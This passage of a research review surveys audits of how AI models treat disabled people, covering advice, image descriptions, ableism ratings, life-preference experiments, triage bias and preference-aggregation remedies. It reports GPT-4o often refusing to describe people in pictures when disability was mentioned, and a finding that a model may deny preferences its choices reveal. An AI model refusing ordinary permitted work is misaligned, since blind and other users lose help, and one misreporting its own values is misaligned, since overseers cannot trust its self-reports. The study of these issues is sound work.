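A model's choice between two options is easier to measure than the tone of its prose. Wohn, Çarık and colleagues (2026), in *Are we writing an advice column for Spock here?*, asked six models for advice on everyday dilemmas and collected 345,000 replies. In one dilemma, a user who feels drained after work asks whether to join colleagues for drinks. In another, a user who is anxious about a date arranged by friends asks whether to go.

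The researchers built the dilemmas around 12 common stereotypes of autistic people. They first checked that the advice changed when a user claimed to have the stereotyped trait, such as being introverted, or its opposite. Then they had the user say only that they were autistic. If the advice changed in the same way as it had for the stereotyped trait, the model was treating "I'm autistic" much like "I'm introverted".

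For four of the 12 stereotypes, most models more often told autistic users to skip social events, avoid confrontation, stick with what they knew and stay away from romance. Of the eleven autistic people Wohn and colleagues interviewed, some found this cautious advice supportive, while others found it infantilising and worried that it would leave vulnerable people lonelier.

Both reactions are reasonable, because the advice could suit one autistic person and not another. Staying in might be right for someone who finds bars unbearably loud. But the user in the dilemma had mentioned no such problem, and the model relied on a generalisation instead. That generalisation may also be wrong, since wanting romance is common among autistic people.

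*Exploring Implicit Perspectives on Autism in Large Language Models Through Multi-Agent Simulations* (2026) found a related assumption in simulated conversations. Models tend to treat conversation between autistic and non-autistic people as difficult only because of the autistic person's deficiencies, for which others must make allowances. Milton's account, on which each side misunderstands the other, would lead to different advice. A non-autistic user who complained about a quiet autistic friend might learn that the friend enjoys sitting together without talking.

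A much bleaker result about autism is unreliable. Garrido-Merchán and Cirera Tirschtigel (2026), in *When Machines Get It Wrong*, gave 178 people in Spain and three AI models a list of true and false statements about autism, and reported error rates of 36.2% for the people and 44.8% for the models. However, the paper's figures for each statement imply that people were wrong only about 24% of the time. Their average agreement with all the statements, true and false, was about 37%, much closer to the reported 36.2%. If the calculation counted agreement with true statements as error, a model could have received a higher error rate for correctly agreeing with more of them.

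### Descriptions of people in pictures

Vision-language models, which describe images in words, can be used to test how much a model infers from the mention of a disability. In *Auditing Disability Representation in Vision-Language Models*, Panda, Yadav and Malviya (2026) gave 15 of these models 200 realistic synthetic pictures of people at work or leisure. Each model described every picture once without any mention of disability and nine times after a prompt suggesting that the person might have a particular kind of disability. The picture stayed the same, so any new claim about the person's feelings or abilities came from the prompt.

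In the researchers' example, a person sits at a computer in a tidy office. The neutral description calls the workspace calm and professional. When the prompt mentions mental health and behavioural disorders, the model describes the person as "withdrawn and tense" and the lighting as possibly reflecting emotional strain.

An AI judge compared the descriptions, and annotators with experience of disability checked a sample of its verdicts. The table gives results for six of the models, as percentages of 1,800 comparisons. The last column gives the results when the researchers added instructions to prevent unsupported claims.

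| Model | Stereotype | Unsupported claim | Partly or fully declined | Unsupported claim, with instructions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.0 | 2.7 | 41.7 | 0.0 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 1.7 | 37.1 | 0.7 | 5.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.2 | 39.1 | 0.2 | 4.0 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 4.1 | 40.9 | 2.1 | 1.3 |
| Grok-4 | 0.2 | 36.8 | 0.1 | 1.3 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.3 | 94.3 | 0.2 | 31.9 |

Most of the commercial models rarely produced explicit stereotypes, but unsupported claims were common. GPT-4o made few unsupported claims, partly because it often declined to describe the person. Such refusals also serve users poorly, especially blind users who want to know what is in a photograph.

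The prompt probably inflated these rates. It called for a description of someone "considering they may have" a disability, and many human writers would take that as a request to say something about the disability. The results show how easily a hint leads models to invent a person's inner life, but they may overstate how often models do this without such a hint. The rates fell sharply after a few instructions were added, which suggests that the models could stick to the evidence when told to.

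### Recognising prejudice

A model that writes careless stories might still recognise prejudice when asked about it. For *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha collected 200 comments, of which 175 were ableist, meaning they expressed prejudice against disabled people. They asked 130 disabled people, 60 non-disabled people and four language models to rate comments from this set for toxicity and ableism.

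| Average rating of the ableist comments, out of 10 | Toxicity | Ableism |
|---|---|---|
| Disabled people | 7.07 | 7.15 |
| Non-disabled people | 6.01 | 6.19 |
| GPT-4 | 6.28 | 7.73 |
| Gemini | 5.32 | 5.49 |
| Claude | 6.50 | 8.23 |
| Llama | 6.91 | 7.34 |

On toxicity, three of the four models were closer to non-disabled people's average rating than to disabled people's, though Claude was only slightly closer. This would be expected if the models had absorbed the majority's judgement. On ableism, only Gemini was closer to non-disabled people, and the other three gave higher ratings than disabled people did. If the models had simply copied the majority, they should have rated ableism lower than disabled people did, too. They may instead have learned that "ableism" is a serious charge without learning how much particular remarks hurt.

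Ratings of individual comments support that explanation. Disabled people gave an average toxicity rating of 9.67 to a remark that autism is a gift because it makes people smart, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. Claude gave an ableism rating of 6.6 to a comment objecting to a slur against people with dwarfism, but disabled people gave the comment 1.33. A moderation system that made the same mistake could delete the complaint about the slur.

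Disabled participants also disliked many of the models' explanations, calling them generic, clinical or judgemental. Participants in another study responded more favourably. Smith, Chilton and Bragg (2026), in *Identifying, Explaining, and Correcting Ableist Language with AI*, showed about 100 disabled people two sets of comments on the ableism in a short story. GPT-4o wrote one set, and the researchers compiled the other from disabled people's answers, editing summaries drafted by GPT-4o. Participants agreed with both sets about equally, but 43.9% preferred the AI-written set overall and 23.4% preferred the other.

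Both results can be right. Phutane and colleagues' participants judged very short explanations and wanted warmth and detail. Smith and colleagues' participants compared two longer sets, and many liked GPT-4o's clear layout. The compiled set merged several people's views, which may have made it less readable than a set written by any one of them. Smith and colleagues also recruited only graduates with some training or coursework in diversity or disability, who may be unusually comfortable with the formal style.

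GPT-4o had also written the stories. The researchers kept asking for a story about a disabled person doing a job or a task until at least two of three disabled readers found ableism in the result. In one, a blind woman named Emily feels "a sense of accomplishment" as the smell of her coffee fills the room. A third of participants considered the sentence ableist because it treats making coffee as a triumph. GPT-4o could therefore explain the fault when asked, but did not avoid it when writing. Recruiting better-informed raters might not fix this if the model already has the information and doesn't use it.

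### Which findings are likely to last

Developers have already replaced most of the tested models. In the picture audit, the newer of the two Claude Haiku versions produced fewer explicit stereotypes but slightly more unsupported claims than the older one. In AccessEval, larger models generally gave more accurate answers but did no better on tone. This is limited evidence about newer systems, but it suggests that developers can remove crude stereotypes without changing how much a model assumes from a diagnosis.

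The best-supported finding is that AI models read too much into a diagnosis. This appeared in the ages of fictional characters, in a choice about whether to go on a date, and in descriptions of an unchanged picture. The audits used different models and measures, so no single faulty judge or word list can explain all the results. The finding that models give dangerous and irrelevant advice is also well supported, although nobody knows how common such advice is now. AccessEval's tone percentages and the comparison of autism myths should carry little weight.

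### What the audits reveal about the value of a life

Someone can have an unfair picture of a person and still think the person's life goes well. A story might misrepresent a woman with an intellectual disability by showing her as childlike, closely supervised and blissfully happy, but it would not portray her wellbeing as low. Likewise, the praise for Emily's coffee suggests low expectations of what blind people can do, which is different from a low estimate of how much they enjoy their lives.

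The cautious advice to autistic users is ambiguous for the same reason. Advice against a date might discount the value of romance for autistic people, or it might value romance equally but reflect a prediction that the evening will be more stressful for them. Either way, a user who followed the advice could miss a relationship.

A few results come closer to showing that models place a low value on disabled lives. Wohn and colleagues mention an earlier study in which a user introduced himself as an autistic father and the model replied that it was sorry to hear that. DisaBench includes a question about whether amputations leave people "less than whole", and both annotators agreed that the reply was harmful. These cases show that models sometimes describe a disability as a misfortune or as something that diminishes a person, but there are too few of them to show how often.

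DisaBench's category for pity and glorification is probably the closest any of these audits came to measuring whether models place a low value on disabled lives. Annotators agreed least on this category's 11 prompts, scoring 0.09 on a scale where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Kim and colleagues think the disagreement reflects real differences among disabled people about what counts as pity. If so, clearer instructions would not produce a single correct label, and researchers would have to report how different groups of disabled people judged each reply.

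None of these audits compared a model's estimate of disabled people's wellbeing with what disabled people report. A simple test would be to ask a model to predict the average mood of dialysis patients, or the share of people with a severe spinal injury who are glad to be alive, and compare its answers with survey results. Researchers would need recent or unpublished surveys, because a model may have memorised the well-known ones. They should also test whether the model uses the right figure when giving advice, since GPT-4o could explain ableism and still write ableist text.

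### Goods that nobody seems to have audited

No published audit appears to cover what models tell parents about signing or cochlear implants, how they discuss cures for autism, or what they say to someone deciding whether to continue a pregnancy after a prenatal diagnosis. If models undervalue what is good in disabled lives, that would matter most in these conversations.

The closest work on deafness is on Electra, an older model that fills gaps in sentences. *Human-Centered Disability Bias Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that a project with three disability organisations found Electra highly sensitive to the words used for deaf and hard-of-hearing people. If chatbots are similarly sensitive, parents who write "hearing-impaired" could get different advice than if they had written "Deaf", perhaps with less about sign language.

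An audit could ask a model the parents' question several hundred times with varied wording. Deaf adults who sign, deaf adults who use speech, and hearing parents of deaf children could then judge the replies separately. The researchers could count how often the model recommended signing from the start, and how often it described a signing community as valuable to the child. These two counts would separate the factual advice from the value judgement, which a score for tone cannot do.

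An assessment of chatbots' prenatal advice should include a comparison with what professionals tell parents. *Disability, Genetic Counseling, and Medical Education* reports that parents want to know what life is like with a child who has Down syndrome, and that professionals often don't tell them. A chatbot that listed heart defects and developmental delays but left out friendships, work and family life would repeat that omission. One that included them might serve parents better than many clinics do, even if it still had some bias.

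### Why the audits cannot identify the cause

*Algorithmic Fragility and Persona Bias in LLM-Generated Autistic Communication* (2026) argues that LLMs marginalise autistic people's ways of communicating because they are trained on majority preferences. This is plausible, since raters may prefer conventional politeness to the frustration, dark humour and blunt criticism found in much autistic writing. But a model's replies also reflect its pretraining text, the developer's written rules and any hidden instructions, and an audit of those replies measures the combined effect of all these influences.

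Some of the bias clearly arises without feedback training. Electra learned from text alone, as did many of the early language models in which researchers found bias against disabled people.

Other behaviour probably does come from later training. One example is GPT-4o's tendency to decline to describe people when a prompt mentioned disability, since people who write about photographs online seldom refuse to describe them. OpenAI may have trained the model to be careful with sensitive personal traits, through raters, written rules or both. This caution made the model less useful but did not necessarily lower its estimate of the value of disabled lives.

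The picture audit includes one training experiment. Panda and colleagues collected pairs of descriptions in which the one that mentioned disability contained an unsupported claim, a stereotype or a focus on deficits. They used direct preference optimisation to train two small models to favour the neutral description. Unsupported claims fell substantially, and stereotypes disappeared from the test results. The experiment shows that training on comparisons can reduce a bias when the comparisons consistently favour better descriptions, but it doesn't show that ordinary raters caused the bias. The training may also have taught the models to ignore disability altogether, which would be a fault in a reply to someone who mentioned it for a reason.

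To find out what majority preferences contribute, researchers would have to compare copies of one pretrained model that differ only in their feedback training. One copy could learn from a general sample of the public, a second could learn in the same way from disabled people with relevant experience, and a third could receive no feedback training. If the first copy gave worse advice about signing than the other two, majority preferences would be the likely cause. If all three gave the same poor advice, the developers would need to look at the pretraining text.

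## How AI models choose between lives

A model can describe a disabled woman politely and still favor someone else's life over hers when it has to choose. Researchers have asked models which of two lives they would rather live, whose lives they would save, and which patient a doctor should see first. Most of these studies varied income, nationality, race or sex rather than disability, so they show more about how models choose in general than about how models value disabled lives.

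### The life-story experiment

In *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs*, Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues (2026) gave OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and about 3,000 Americans the same pairs of life stories and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. Each story covers a whole life in three to five paragraphs. One follows Mia, a folk musician who toured with her brothers, collected cowboy boots, never married and died of meningitis.

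The economists started from 28 basic stories and varied some details at random. The main character died at any age from 60 to 90, and earned up to a third more or less than was typical for the job. In a quarter of the pairs, one of the two stories included a sentence about hardship at work, and a sentence about good health appeared equally often. People made nearly 30,000 choices. GPT-5.4 received the same pairs and was told it was an adult American. In one version it answered with a single letter, and in the other it reasoned first.

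Two people who saw the same pair chose the same life 61% of the time. GPT-5.4's choice matched a given person's about 66% of the time without reasoning and 68% with it, so the model predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. Two people may disagree because they want different things, or because one of them was not paying much attention. To separate these explanations, the economists showed 2,051 people one of their pairs again four weeks later. They made the same choice 74% of the time, so people's own earlier choices predicted their later ones better than the model predicted people's choices.

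### Separating carelessness from disagreement

The economists assumed that each person truly prefers one life in a pair but sometimes answers at random. If the share of random answers is *n*, the correlation between a person's first and second answers should be (1 − *n*)². The actual correlation was 0.489, so people behaved as if they answered at random about 30% of the time. The figure for GPT-5.4 was about 9% without reasoning and 6% with it.

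The correlation between different people's answers was lower still, at 0.217. Random answers alone cannot explain the gap between 0.489 and 0.217, so some of the disagreement must be real. The economists used that gap, and an assumption about how opinion varies from pair to pair, to estimate that on average about 80% of people truly prefer one life in a pair and 20% prefer the other.

The last step estimates how often the model picks up the majority's preference:

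Correlation between people and model = *f* × (1 − *n*) × (1 − *k*) × (1 − 2*m*)

Here *f* is the share of pairs in which the model follows the majority's preference, *k* is the share of its answers that are random, and *m* is the average minority share. The last term reflects that a model siding with the majority agrees with a share 1 − *m* of people and disagrees with a share *m*. If GPT-5.4 without reasoning followed the majority in every pair, its correlation with people's choices would be 0.70 × 0.91 × 0.59, or about 0.38. The actual correlation was 0.326, or 86% of that. With reasoning, the same calculation gives 92%.

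The calculation assumes that the model chooses at random in the remaining pairs, and so sides with the majority in half of them. GPT-5.4 would then side with the majority in about 93% of all pairs without reasoning and 96% with it. These estimates are rough because the standard errors on the 86% and 92% figures are about 12 percentage points. The data are also compatible with a model that always follows the majority.

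### What happens to the minority's choice

On the economists' assumptions, GPT-5.4 would give its usual answer to a pair about 96% or 97% of the time if asked repeatedly. When most people share that answer, the model would choose the other life only 3% or 4% of the time, although a fifth of people prefer it. Feedback training can have this effect, but the life-story experiment can't show that it did so here, because the economists tested only models that had already gone through later training.

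When a prompt asks for one choice from an adult American, giving the most common answer is reasonable. The economists wanted to estimate typical preferences, not reproduce the full range. Losing that range becomes a problem when someone uses the model's answer instead of asking people. Abdel Haq and colleagues recommend models as a cheap complement to surveys and suggest that models could help where surveys are costly, ethically difficult or impossible. Some disabled people cannot answer a questionnaire, and a model answering in their place might give only what most other people would want.

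In this experiment, the people in the minority varied from pair to pair. A man who would give up ten years of life for a more exciting career might be in the minority on one pair and in the majority on the next, so nobody was necessarily outvoted every time. But deaf signers could be in the minority on every pair that includes a deaf character. A model that follows the majority would then repeatedly misrepresent the same people on the question they know most about.

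Telling the model more about a person did little to help. The economists added each respondent's age, gender, marital status and number of children to the prompt, then added their answers to eight attitude questions. In one, respondents rated how well the statement "I would rather die than live with debilitating pain" described them, and the average rating was 6.8 out of 10.

| Correlation with people's choices | GPT-5.4 without reasoning | GPT-5.4 with reasoning |
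|---|---|---|
| No personal details | 0.326 | 0.356 |
| Age, gender and family | 0.330 | 0.360 |
| The same, plus attitudes | 0.356 | 0.331 |

The added details changed the model's choices but brought them hardly any closer to people's own. Disability was not among the details, but the result suggests that a deaf user who mentions that she is deaf may get different advice that is no closer to what she wants.

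Less capable models followed the majority less reliably. The estimates were 70% for GPT-4o mini and 73% for GPT-4.1 mini, compared with 97% for o3, a larger model that reasons before answering. The margins of error overlap, so the exact ranking is uncertain. If the pattern is real, more capable models will not solve the minority's problem by themselves, because they will become more accurate about what most people prefer.

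### The sentence about good health

The sentence about good health is the part of the experiment closest to disability. It had 4.7 times as much influence on GPT-5.4's choices as on people's when the model answered directly, and 3.6 times as much when it reasoned first. Taken alone, those figures suggest the model values health far more than people do.

The human estimate is too imprecise to support that conclusion. People may have given the sentence no weight, or more than three times the estimated weight, and the higher figure would put them close to the model. Random answers also make every influence on people's choices look weaker than it is, which accounts for a factor of about 1.3 in the comparison.

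The sentences described health and fitness, not disability. Mia took care of herself and was seldom ill. Ryan, a pastor, stays in shape by mountain biking with his wife on Saturday mornings. A deaf person could do all of that, and a reader might prefer Ryan's life simply because the biking sounds fun.

Even if the economists had varied disability, a close match between GPT-5.4 and the public would have been hard to interpret. They acknowledge that they cannot yet tell whether models recover people's real preferences or reproduce their systematic biases. Healthy people badly misjudged how they would feel on dialysis, so a model could correctly predict which life they would choose but be wrong about which would feel better. The evidence is also limited because the question, like a time trade-off in health economics, is about what people want for themselves, not whose life matters more.

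### Exchange rates between lives

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to measure directly how models trade some lives against others. They showed a model two outcomes, such as different numbers of people saved in different countries, and asked which it would prefer, requiring it to answer "A" or "B". They asked each question with the options in both orders, because the order often affects which option a model picks.

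They then gave each outcome a utility, a number for how strongly the model's choices favour it, using a formula that predicts the choices:

P(x over y) = Φ[(μ(x) − μ(y)) ÷ √(σ²(x) + σ²(y))]

In this formula, μ is an outcome's average utility and σ² measures how much that utility varies from one answer to the next. Φ turns the gap into a probability, much as the logistic function does in the Bradley-Terry model. Next, they fitted a curve for each group of people:

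Utility of saving N people = *a* × ln(N) + *b*

The exchange rate between two groups is the ratio of the numbers of people at which their utilities are equal. Suppose *a* is 1 for both groups, and *b* is 2.3 for the first and 0 for the second. Saving one person from the first group has a utility of 2.3. Saving N people from the second has a utility of ln(N), which reaches 2.3 when N is about 10. The model's choices would then imply that one life in the first group is worth about ten in the second.

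By this method, GPT-4o's choices implied that one Japanese life was worth about ten American lives. Mazeika and colleagues add that the same model may deny such a preference when asked directly. They also found that more capable models have similar utilities, and suspect this is because the models learned from much the same text. If they are right, models from several companies could all place a low value on disabled lives for reasons largely unrelated to any company's raters.

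The published rates don't provide such an estimate, however. *Utility Engineering* describes its comparison groups as countries, animal species and specific people or entities, and gives no example involving disabled people. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026), which re-examines the method, compares deaths averted and years of life added across seven regions.

There are two reasons not to take the rates literally. The calculation magnifies small errors because it converts differences in utility into ratios. In the example above, an error of 0.7 in *b* would double or halve the exchange rate. The question is also ambiguous. A model might choose to save people in a poor country because they are less likely to get help from anyone else, which is a judgement about need, not worth. A test of disability would have the same problem, since sympathy might lead a model to save a disabled person, and a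 guess about how long they will live might lead it not to.

Models' choices also depend on the setting. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* found that changing a model's deployment context shifted its ranking of countries. A preference that appears when a researcher asks for "A" or "B" might therefore be weaker, or reversed, when the same model is deployed as a hospital assistant. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026), the rankings fitted for seven models predicted 94.4% of the choices set aside for testing, but the paper reports a gap between those preferences and the models' behavior. Consistent answers to a questionnaire are therefore weak evidence that a model would act on them.

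Small changes of wording can matter even more. In *How Utilitarian Are OpenAI's Models Really?*, Himmelreich (2026) tested models on the trolley problem, in which pulling a lever diverts a runaway trolley so that it kills one person instead of five. GPT-4o answered yes to "Should I pull the lever?" 14% of the time, but answered yes 99% of the time when the question was whether pulling the lever was morally permissible. Most of the difference came from refusals and unclear answers to the first question. Nine days earlier, the same version of GPT-4o had answered yes to the first question 30% of the time. An exchange rate for disabled lives would need to stay consistent across several wordings and dates before anyone relied on it.

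Mazeika and colleagues also tried to correct a model's utilities by training it to match a simulated assembly of American citizens. Its agreement with the assembly's majority rose from 73.2% to 90.6%. This training might correct how the model weighs lives by nationality, if most citizens think lives in different countries count equally. But it could also teach the model the majority's low estimate of the value of disabled lives, because the target is again a pooled preference.

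### The ride-offer dilemma

An older study, *Bias in Decision-Making for AI's Ethical Dilemmas* (Yan, Zhu and Xu, 2025), did vary disability. The researchers gave GPT-3.5 Turbo and Claude 3.5 Sonnet a scenario in which the model is driving home on a snowy night, meets people who need a lift, and has room for only one. They asked each model 200 times to choose between "Disabled" and "Non-disabled", with no other difference between the options, although the prompt mentioned three people.

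In their results section, Yan and colleagues report that GPT-3.5 favoured the disabled person and Claude the non-disabled one. Their score for this difference implies that GPT-3.5 chose the disabled person more than three times as often as Claude did, so Claude must have chosen the non-disabled person in over two-thirds of its clear answers. In the discussion section, however, they list non-disabled people among the groups that GPT-3.5 favoured, and describe Claude as more balanced. They do not explain the contradiction.

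The study would be weak evidence about the value of a life even if its two sections had consistent results. A driver might offer the lift to a disabled person because walking home through snow would be harder for them. Both models are also long out of date.

### Which patient comes first

Emergency department staff decide which patients to treat first, and they often make mistakes. *Uncovering Latent Bias in LLM-Based Emergency Department Triage Through Proxy Variables* (2026) cites a study of more than five million visits in which staff gave the wrong priority to about a third of the most urgent cases. An AI model that did better than staff overall could still do worse for disabled patients.

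The most useful test so far is by Philip Jarrett and colleagues, published in *npj Digital Medicine*. UT Southwestern's *Artificial intelligence-enabled triage tools may reflect human biases* (2026) explains that they took records from two American hospitals and paired patients who had seemed about equally ill on arrival. They asked three open-source models which patient in each pair was more likely to get worse and which should have priority, then added details to the records to see whether the answers changed.

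Alexander (2026), in *Scientists tested AI tools that help ERs decide who goes first*, reports that researchers ran 221,556 comparisons between patients, using 18 kinds of added detail. A history of psychiatric emergencies and frequent emergency visits were among the most harmful details, turning a model's choice away from the patient who later got worse in up to 9.5% and 9.4% of comparisons respectively. Stigmatising phrases were more harmful than neutral descriptions of the same facts, by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Race, language and insurance status had no consistent harmful effect.

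A history of psychiatric emergencies only partly overlaps with disability. It would cover both a woman with schizophrenia, a lasting psychiatric impairment, and a man who recovered from a single crisis after a bereavement. Alexander mentions no result for deafness, paralysis or any other sensory or physical disability. Within those limits, the finding is good evidence that a psychiatric label can lead a model to give someone lower priority.

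This test also has an advantage over exchange rates, because the researchers knew which patients had got worse. A model that moved such a patient down the queue made a medical mistake, whatever anyone thinks about the value of a life. The model may have attributed psychiatric patients' physical symptoms to their mental health, so the mistake doesn't show that it valued their lives less.

Wong (2026), in *Gender-Dependent Diagnostic Substitution in LLM Medical Triage*, gave three models the same symptoms, including a persistent headache and blurred vision, and varied the patient's gender and age. Claude Sonnet 4.6 sent 96.7% of young men to the emergency room but only 6.7% of young women, and the other two models showed smaller gaps in the same direction. The models rated the symptoms as similarly severe in both sexes, but they tended to give the women a diagnosis that is more common in young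 women and then treated the case as less urgent.

Doctors make a similar mistake, called diagnostic overshadowing, when they attribute a disabled patient's new symptom to a condition they already know about. If a man with cerebral palsy has a stroke and his speech suddenly becomes less clear, a model could attribute the change to his cerebral palsy. Other triage studies would not detect this. For example, *From Promising Capabilities to Pervasive Bias* (Lee, Shang and colleagues, 2026) examined bias by sex and race.

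### Treatment withdrawal and assisted dying

Quality of life should play no part in deciding whom to see first in an emergency department, but it has much more influence on decisions about life support. A low estimate of disabled people's quality of life would therefore be more likely to show up in life-support decisions than in triage.

Researchers could describe two patients on ventilators with the same chance of surviving pneumonia, one of whom has used a wheelchair for 20 years, and ask a model whether doctors should continue treating each of them. The descriptions have to state the chance of survival. Otherwise, a model might recommend less treatment for the wheelchair user because it assumed that patient was more likely to die.

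To test how a model handles assisted dying, researchers could send it two messages from people who say they want to die, identical except that one writer mentions he is paralysed. If the model offered the paralysed man information about assisted dying and the other person crisis support, it would be treating paralysis as a reason to die. The researchers would need to specify the local law, since some places restrict assisted dying to terminally ill people and others do not. They should also test the model with both a man who was paralysed last month and one who has had years to adjust.

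### The missing experiment

None of these studies put the same choices to disabled people, non-disabled people and AI models. Researchers could adapt the life-story method to do so by adding a disability to one story in each pair and varying the type of disability, when it began, whether it involves pain, and how much support the person has. They would also have to ask respondents whether they are disabled. Abdel Haq and colleagues adjusted their sample to match American adults on age, gender, race, education and income, but not on disability.

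Each group should answer three separate questions: which life they would prefer for themselves, which person's life went better, and which person should get a scarce treatment. A hearing man could reasonably choose a hearing life for himself, judge that the deaf character's life went better, and toss a coin to decide who gets the treatment. Someone who saw only his first answer might wrongly conclude that he valued deaf people less.

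Researchers should test versions of the models from before and after feedback training. A model fresh from pretraining may not follow an instruction to choose "A" or "B", so researchers could compare the probabilities it assigns to the two letters as the next word. Suppose that 45% of deaf signers and 15% of hearing people choose the deaf character's life for themselves. Different answers from the models could then indicate different causes.

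| Model's choice of the deaf life before feedback training | After | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | 15% | The pretraining text already favoured hearing people's preference |
| 30% | 15% | Later training moved the model towards hearing people's preference |
| 30% | 3% | Later training exaggerated hearing people's preference |
| 15% | 45% | Later training moved the model towards deaf people's preference |

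A change after feedback training could come from the raters, the developer's written rules or both, so this experiment would complement one that trains copies of the same model on different people's feedback. The researchers should also use several wordings, repeat the test on different days, and swap the order of the stories. When GPT-5.4 answered without reasoning, it strongly favoured whichever story came second, while people slightly favoured the first.

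The human part would be the most expensive. In the life-story study, nearly 30,000 choices were too few to measure how much people cared about a sentence on good health. Mentioning a disability in every pair instead of a quarter of them would halve the uncertainty for the same number of choices, and a disability would probably affect choices more than a sentence saying that Mia was seldom ill. But the researchers would need enough people with each condition to compare them with everyone else, and a general survey panel would include very few deaf signers. To find more, the researchers would have to recruit through deaf organisations and offer the stories in sign language, which would also reach people who seldom take part in written surveys.

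## Proposed remedies: asking differently, or relying less on preferences

A company that wanted its model to stop discounting disabled lives could change whose preferences it collects and how it combines them. Or it could train the model to meet written standards instead of treating preferences as the target. The case of the deaf baby is hard for either approach because the parents and nearly all the raters are hearing, and the baby, who has the most at stake, is too young to have an opinion.

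### Choosing different raters

Recruiting more disabled raters is the simplest change, but in the signing example, signers had to make up about 43% of the pool before the model was equally likely to give either reply. A representative sample would not include that many, so a developer would have to choose raters to suit the question. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) suggest choosing the people whom a possible harm would affect most directly, because their interests may deserve priority and they tend to know more about the harm. For the parents' question, that means deaf adults rather than disabled people in general.

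Some people could be given a veto rather than only a rating. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues consider letting copyright holders veto a majority's wish for a model that copies their work, and DisaBench gave disabled contributors a veto over its categories of harm. A veto protects a group however small it is, but it is better for ruling things out than for deciding what to say. If deaf adults vetoed a reply that calls deafness a tragedy, someone would still have to decide what the model should tell the parents.

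Jury learning, which Gordon and colleagues introduced in 2022, lets a developer choose a different panel for each kind of question. A model learns to predict how each rater would judge a piece of text. The developer then specifies the make-up of a jury, and the system combines the predicted verdicts of raters who fit it. For the parents' question, a jury of 12 might contain four deaf adults who sign, four deaf adults who use speech and four hearing parents of deaf children. Someone still has to choose the mix, but critics can see it and argue for a different one.

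The verdicts are only predictions, and a model trained on ratings from few deaf people may predict their verdicts badly. Inventing the jurors is riskier. Zohny (2025), in *Simulating Ethics*, had an OpenAI model play two panels of six characters who debated how to share 32 ventilators among 58 patients. Both panels included a disability-rights advocate and chose the same policy, but replacing two of the other characters changed the arguments and final positions of the four who stayed, including the advocate. Such a debate may turn up arguments that a hospital committee has missed. The committee cannot learn from it what disabled people think, because the advocate's opinions come from a researcher's description and the model's training.

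### Separate reward models for each group

Pooling hides the signers' disagreement because one reward model has to fit everyone. A developer could instead train a reward model for each group. In the earlier example, hearing raters chose reply A, which treats signing as a fallback, with probability 0.8, and signers chose it with probability 0.1. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, A's reward is 1.39 higher than B's for hearing raters, while B's is 2.20 higher than A's for signers.

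The developer then has to decide how to use the two models. Matching each user with their own group's reward model would suit a deaf adult asking for herself, but it would fail the baby. The parents are hearing, so their chatbot would learn from hearing raters alone and give reply A 99.9% of the time, slightly more often than if the developer had pooled all the raters.

Averaging the two groups' rewards with equal weight, whatever the groups' sizes, would help the signers a great deal. With β at 0.2, the model would give A only about 12% of the time. But the result depends on how the developer defines the groups. If deaf adults who use speech count as a third group and choose A with probability 0.7, the model would give A about 52% of the time.

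Another method maximises the reward of whichever group is worst off, and Chakraborty and colleagues named their 2024 version of it MaxMin-RLHF. "Worst off" here means least satisfied with the replies, which need not mean having the hardest life. Comparisons reveal only the gap between two rewards, so the developer also has to decide what counts as zero. Suppose each group's less preferred reply counts as 0. If the model gives A with probability *p*, then:

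Hearing group's average reward = 1.39*p*

Signers' average reward = 2.20(1 − *p*)

The smaller of the two is as large as possible when they are equal, which happens when *p* is about 0.61. If each group's preferred reply counts as 0 instead, the same method gives A only 39% of the time. The comparisons don't show which starting point is right. Either way, the answer is the same whether signers are a tenth of the population or one person in 1,000, as long as the developer has enough signers to measure their preferences.

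Giving some parents A and others B at random is an odd way to be fair to both groups. The method works better when the drafts include a compromise, such as a reply that recommends signing from the start and also explains how to support speech. If each group values that reply at 1 on the first scale, it beats the random mixture, which gives each group 0.85. The model would then recommend the compromise every time, however few the signers. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues add that a developer can use a rule like this without believing that society should always favour the worst off. The developer can treat the rule as a tool and judge it by its results.

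### Keeping disagreement in the data

The best evidence on combining ratings comes from a study of gender, not disability. In *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) asked 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate a model's replies to gender-related prompts. About three people rated each reply. The researchers trained seven fairly small models on the toxicity ratings, varying how they handled disagreement between raters.

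| Treatment of the ratings | Fall in the models' toxicity score |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 0.242 |
| Average the ratings | 0.229 |
| Take the majority's rating | 0.158 |
| Take one person's rating | 0.146 |
| Use only unanimous ratings | 0.039 |

Keeping every rating reduced toxicity about 53% more than majority voting did. Averaging did almost as well, even though it reduces the ratings for each reply to one number, so the benefit seems to come from using all the ratings rather than from preserving disagreement. Training only on replies with unanimous ratings may have done worst partly because people disagreed about roughly 85% of the replies, which left little to train on.

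Ali and colleagues recorded participants' gender, age, ethnicity, politics and country, but not whether they were disabled. The raters' gender affected how toxic the models were, but the method of combining ratings had a larger effect. Models that learned from women's ratings were slightly less toxic than models that learned from men's, by 0.035, which is less than half the difference between keeping every rating and majority voting.

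The results may not carry over to disability. Reply A is polite, so reducing toxicity would not remove it. Keeping every rating would not help the signers either, because the earlier calculation already counted each person's choice separately and the model still gave A 99.3% of the time. The study also found that five-point ratings reduced toxicity about 22% more than two-way ratings did. This finding looks more useful, because a five-point scale lets raters show how strongly they object to a reply, which a choice between two replies barely records.

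### Answers that present several views

Conitzer and colleagues suggest that a model could use voting rules that select several winning answers, then combine those answers into a single reply. The parents might read how deaf adults who sign, deaf adults who use speech, and hearing parents of deaf children each describe their lives. The reply should still state the facts plainly, because presenting the old fear that signing harms speech as one view among several would mislead the parents.

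Allocating places in proportion to support would leave signers out of most lists. If a reply has room for three views, a group needs about a third of the voters to be sure of a place. So few people are deaf from birth that a proportional list would need several hundred entries to guarantee them a place. The developer would have to choose the views for their relevance to the question, which a vote of the general public does not measure.

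### Informed preferences and preferences about other people

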